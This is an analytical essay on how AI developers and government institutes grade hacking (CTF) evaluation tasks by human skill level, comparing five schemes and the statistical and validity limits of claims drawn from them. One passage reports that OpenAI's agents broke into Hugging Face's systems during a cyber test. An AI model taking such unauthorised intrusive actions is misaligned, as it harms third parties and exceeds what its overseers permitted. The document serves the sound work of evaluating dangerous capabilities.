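The case for graded tasks as an early warning is mostly practical. They are cheap, and testers can repeat them with every new model, which is hard to do with studies that need dozens of volunteers. They also gave useful warning at least once. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* cited the jump in the company's CTF scores since August and announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High. Eight weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated that way.

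A threshold that serves as an early warning has to be triggered before a model becomes dangerous, but it doesn't have to describe human attackers' skills accurately. A false alarm leads to some extra testing and perhaps some unnecessary safeguards.

Ruling out a High rating because of a low CTF score assumes that a dangerous model must do well on its own. That is reasonable if the danger is automation, but under OpenAI's December post a model could also count as High if it would "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model could do that while failing many professional CTF tasks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, similarly argues that AI might "massively boost humans" before it automates anything, and that the High threshold would miss this. It also considers cyber misuse a relatively low-stakes risk, because a company can withdraw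 a model once it notices small-scale abuse. Withdrawal works only if people use the model through the company's own service, since the company can't take back copies they have downloaded.

A saturated tier also provides no warning and can no longer rule anything out, so the decision depends on the remaining tests, as it did with Astra.

The Frontier Model Forum raises the possibility that a model might help each novice only slightly but help a great many of them, and that the combined effect could overwhelm defenders. Neither graded tasks nor a small trial would settle whether a model poses this risk. A trial with 31 novices could easily miss a small gain per person, and the number of attacks would depend on how many people tried.

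*Path to Astra* lists two ways the model could cause severe harm: malicious people might use it, or it might take harmful actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI had reason to worry about the second, since its own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test in July. Uplift evidence is not relevant to this danger because no attacker's skill level applies, so the right thing to measure is what the model can do alone. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise its framework to reflect more capable models and the environments in which they operate.

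## The schemes compared, and the claims they can support

The table sets the five schemes side by side.

| Scheme | Labels | What the label is read from | Who assigned it | Tasks per tier | Attempts and budget | Human data published | Has the definition changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High-school, collegiate, professional | Level of contest (2024); skills the solution needs (2025) | Apparently one in-house expert | Not published; 172 in all (2024), 63 in the newest set | 10 or 12 attempts of 30 to 60 tool rounds (2024); later 16, scored as pass@12, no limit given | None for hacking | Yes. In July 2026 an earlier model's failures decided which tasks to include |
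| UK AISI | Technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner, expert | Experience a solver would need | Task's creator, then one in-house researcher (2024) | 18, 25, 19, 8 (July 2026 subset) | 10 attempts, later 5; 2.5 or 50 million tokens | Experts timed on over a third of tasks; no scores by tier | "Expert" went from "veteran" to 10 years or more |
| Google DeepMind | Easy, medium, hard | Strength of attacker needed | Unnamed experts | 8, 28, 12 | 50 to 100 attempts per hard task (2025) | None for these tasks | Grades no, some tasks yes |
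| Anthropic | Easy, medium, hard, expert | Score for the intended solution on Irregular's SOLVE scale | A judge who knows the solution | 29, 15, 14 (May 2025) | 30 attempts, later the average of single attempts | None for the suite; Claude's places in live contests | First solve time for Cybench tasks from September 2025 |
| US AISI, then CAISI | "Professional-level" for the whole set | Contests the tasks come from | The Stanford team that built Cybench | 40, ungraded | 10 attempts of 100 messages (2024) | First solve time for every task | CAISI has dropped the label |

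Four of the schemes sort tasks into ordered tiers, and the US tasks can also be ordered by first solve time. Employees of the tester or its contractors usually decide the order. The top tiers have only 8 to 14 tasks where the tester publishes a number. Outsiders cannot inspect most of the tasks, because the testers wrote them privately or, like OpenAI, picked public challenges without listing them.

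The schemes differ most in how they compare AI with people. UK AISI defines its levels by human experience but has published no results from people at each level. The US institute is the only one with a human result for every task, though it defined no levels.

### One word, several meanings

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) uses "expert-level" both for whole contests, such as DEF CON, and for individual challenges in the university contest it studies, which had more of them than usual. UK AISI uses "expert" to mean ten or more years of experience, while Irregular uses it to mean a score of at least 9 out of 10 on its scale, without specifying a number of years.

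"Professional" is used just as loosely. US AISI used it for contests that anyone could enter, while OpenAI based it on the knowledge that its own expert thought a task required. UK AISI counts years of professional experience, so someone with a year in the job is a professional but ranks as an apprentice on its scale. A task in OpenAI's professional tier could therefore belong in any of the top three UK tiers.

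A single puzzle can therefore get several labels. Cybench's RPGO task is labeled "professional-level" based on the contest it came from, but it is comparable to a hard university task. It would be "medium" under the time limits Anthropic used in September 2025.

Readers and journalists draw six kinds of claim from such labels. Each needs more evidence than the one before.

### "It solved x% of the tasks at this level"

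To support this claim, a report has to state the number of tasks and attempts, the budget, and the rule for counting a task as solved. The US half of the 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives all of these. It also lists four models' success rates over ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench tasks, so a reader can recalculate the scores under a different rule. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that all testers should publish results task by task, because totals alone make it hard for outsiders to check what a test measures.

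Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish counts of solved tasks, and UK AISI has published the sizes of its tiers. OpenAI published its three-tier scores without solved-task counts or tier sizes.

Even a simple count requires decisions about what to include. In the 2024 tests, the models sometimes found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous. UK AISI identified these cases by hand and counted them as correct. That seems fair, but a tester who relied only on automatic marking would have reported a lower score for the same attempts.

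### "It does better on the lower tiers"

The UK results of 2024 support this well. The upgraded Sonnet solved 26 of 29 non-expert tasks and 5 of 14 apprentice tasks, a difference too large to be luck. UK AISI's April 2026 results are less useful here because the upper two tiers had a much larger token budget, but its July comparison of open and closed models allowed 2.5 million tokens at all four levels. Evidence from the other schemes is mixed. GPT-4o scored higher on OpenAI's professional tasks than on its collegiate ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved half of Google DeepMind's medium tasks and half of its hard ones.

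When scores do fall from tier to tier, the tiers reflect something about difficulty for models, but they may not reflect different kinds of skill. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 AI tests rank 53 models. Two tests of reasoning ranked the models no more alike than a test of reasoning and a test of knowledge did, so the labels on those tests may not identify separate abilities.

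The same check would be easy to run on hacking tiers. If the same models lead in every tier, "apprentice" and "expert" may be easy and hard versions of one test. The tiers would still work for ranking models, but they would give no reason to think that a model has learned what a person learns in the years between the two levels.

### "It has improved"

To show that models have improved, testers need to keep the tasks, budget and scaffold the same. UK AISI comes closest, with its subset of 70 tasks, fixed token limit and simple scaffold. The accuracy of the tier names matters little here. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, notes more generally that a test can usefully detect a real change even if it is unsuitable as a broad label for ability. The rise from under 9% to 50% on apprentice-level tasks is an improvement whether or not those tasks match what apprentices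 can do.

The speed of improvement is less certain. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. When AISI recalculated the second figure leaving out each model in turn, it got between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend therefore does not depend on any single model, although it still comes from a small number of models and one set of tasks.

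OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. Four months after its GPT-4o results, it allowed o1 up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, twice the previous limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* described the rise from 27% to 76% in 2025 as a "surge in model performance", but part of the rise came from compaction.

Anthropic's stricter scoring of Cybench worked against the upward trend, which makes the improvement there more convincing.

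### Five tasks against four

In the UK's November 2024 figures, the upgraded Sonnet completed five of 14 apprentice-level tasks (36%) and its predecessor completed four (29%), so the apparent progress is a difference of one task.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to show the uncertainty of a percentage from a small sample. For a share p of n tasks, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

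where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 5/14 and n = 14, the middle of the interval is 39% and it extends 22 points either way, from about 16% to 61%. For 4 of 14 it runs from about 12% to 55%. The two intervals cover nearly the same range.

This calculation treats the 14 tasks as a random sample of all possible apprentice-level tasks. US AISI and UK AISI interpret their own error bars similarly, as mostly showing how the result might differ with other tasks.

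Both models attempted the same tasks, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Tasks that both solved or both failed don't show which model is better, so the comparison uses only tasks that exactly one model solved. If the models are equally good, either is equally likely to be the one that solved each of these tasks. Suppose the new Sonnet solved the same four tasks as the old one, plus one more. The comparison would then rest on a single task, which had an even chance of favoring the new Sonnet if the models were equally good.

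Six such tasks, all solved by the same model, would be fairly good evidence, because the chance of that with equally capable models is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With five tasks it is about 6%. To be six tasks ahead, the new Sonnet would have had to solve ten of the 14. A tier would need about 84 tasks for a true lead of one task in 14 to produce a six-task lead, even if the better model solved every task that the other one did. The largest tier in UK AISI's subset has 25 tasks.

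The new Sonnet led GPT-4o by five tasks to none in the same tier, but even that lead falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level that researchers often use.

### "It beats another developer's model"

Scores in developers' own reports cannot show how models from different companies compare. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI reported 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These similar scores don't show that the models were equally capable, because Anthropic's is pass@10 on the Cybench tasks it could run, while OpenAI's is pass@12 on its own selection of tasks.

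A fair comparison needs one tester to give all the models the same tasks and limits, and to put similar effort into setting each of them up. The government institutes come closest to this, but they have been cautious about comparing models. AISI says the Trends Report of December 2025 is not meant to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". In 2024 the two institutes wrote that their comparisons with other models were only an aid to interpretation. They had tuned their agents mainly for Claude, which was sensible for finding out whether it was more dangerous than existing models but biased the comparison against GPT-4o.

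In July 2026, AISI matched open models with closed ones that performed similarly. This comparison is stronger because it uses simulated networks as well as 70 tasks in four tiers. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the comparison may slightly overestimate how far they lag behind closed ones.

Whether one model is "as good as" another also depends on what the tester holds equal. AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, but prices per token vary widely. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could make over 40 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus 4.5, so a model that looks equal or slightly weaker in a tier may be the more useful one.

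CAISI's later method, which ranks models without any human label, suits this claim best.

### "It has the skill of a person at that level"

None of the five schemes has the evidence for this claim, which is how people at each level do on the tasks.

UK AISI's chemistry and biology tests show why human baselines matter. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on its open-ended biology questions and 48% on the chemistry ones. A model that scored 45% in biology would have beaten these experts, but without their scores it would seem to have failed. The expert-level hacking tasks have no human baseline. Mythos Preview's 73% on them could be below expert level, if people with ten years of experience would solve 95%, or well above it, if they would solve half because few experts know both cryptography and memory corruption.

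AISI has measured how long human experts take to complete tasks, but it has not published how many experts failed or how apprentices and practitioners performed on the same tasks.

Testing specialists would call this a problem of validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) separates two parts of the question that apply here:

- *Content validity* is about coverage. A test should include the whole of an ability and not just the part that is easy to measure. The UK suite of 2024 left out social engineering and knowledge of critical infrastructure, and no suite of CTF tasks covers a hacker's whole job.
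- *Criterion validity* is about agreement with an outside measure of the same ability. For "practitioner-level", the obvious measure is how practitioners perform. Irregular's check of its scale against one contest is evidence of this kind, but only for the order of the tasks.

Tests of other AI abilities often have the same weakness. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 tests for language models. More than half gave no definition, or a contested one, of the ability they were meant to measure, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. UK AISI at least defines its levels, so others can check them.

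### "It would let a less skilled person work at that level"

This claim matters most for misuse, and testing it requires a trial with people. UK AISI has run one in biology. People without a scientific background who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol as people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group succeeded, for example, about 54% of the group using models would have succeeded.

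None of the five hacking schemes includes such a comparison. To show that beginners with the model work "at practitioner level", testers would need to try the tasks with practitioners who don't have the model, as well as with beginners.

### What would make a tier meaningful

The most important step is to have people at each skill level attempt the tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a general method in which a large sample of people get the same instructions, tools and answer format as the AI system. It recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most of those adults would solve none of the hacking tasks, so testers would have to recruit by experience instead.

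The rule about equal conditions does carry over. In 2024, US AISI compared Sonnet with biology experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Without tools, the model did much worse than the experts, who had often relied on software. With tools, the same model did better than the experts on the same questions.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, shows the work involved in setting a human baseline. The team recruited 24 people with research experience related to the tasks and paid each to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, with the same time and computing limits as the models, and the best human attempt became the expert baseline. Like a first solve time, this sets a high bar, and the average would be more useful for a tier such as "apprentice".

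The *TasteVal* experts wrote their code with the same AI model that the systems under test used, but they could not ask AI to design experiments or interpret results. Hacking trials would need a similar rule, because many security professionals now work with AI tools, and an "expert" score from people who used them would mean something different from a score from people who did not.

Testers should also describe the people in their human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls for reports to give their number and qualifications, how they were recruited, and what resources they could use. A report that calls its baseline participants "experts" should name their field. If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. None of these requirements is specific to biology, so hacking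 reports could adopt them unchanged.

A second improvement would be to have several people rate each task independently and to publish how far they agree. At half an hour per task, two more raters would need only 35 hours each to rate UK AISI's 70 tasks. If the raters often disagreed about whether a task was practitioner or expert level, readers would know to give that boundary little weight.

Finally, testers should keep the tasks the same, or rerun the older models when the tasks change. But public tasks end up in training data, and even private ones become too easy over time. Testers could keep the tasks private and publish each task's results under a code number, along with how many people at each level solved it.

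### Are such trials practical?

The usual reply is that trials with people are slow and expensive, while new models arrive every month. This objection has some merit, because a developer with a few weeks to test a model before release cannot wait until twenty security professionals are each free for a week.

But the participants don't have to repeat the trial for each model. OpenAI revised its hacking tasks in July 2025 and used them until April 2026, when they were too easy for GPT-5.5. One trial in the summer of 2025 would have given a human reference point for at least six models.

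The cost also looks manageable for a single tier. If ten experts and ten practitioners each spent up to eight hours on each of UK AISI's eight expert-level tasks, the work would take at most 1,280 hours. At the $60 an hour that Lin, Jones, Jasper and colleagues gave for a professional tester, that comes to at most about $77,000. Running a model on the same tasks costs only a few hundred dollars, but developing one costs far more than $77,000. Finding ten people who have the right experience and are allowed to see confidential tasks would probably be harder than covering the cost.

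Human trials are harder to run on the cyber ranges. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, so a trial with enough people to compare several skill levels would take months of participants' time. For those tests it makes more sense to describe the network and count the steps a model completes.

Testers who can't run a trial could also stop naming levels after human skill. UK AISI's tiers would track progress just as well if they were called levels 1 to 4, with a note on what the tasks in each level involve.
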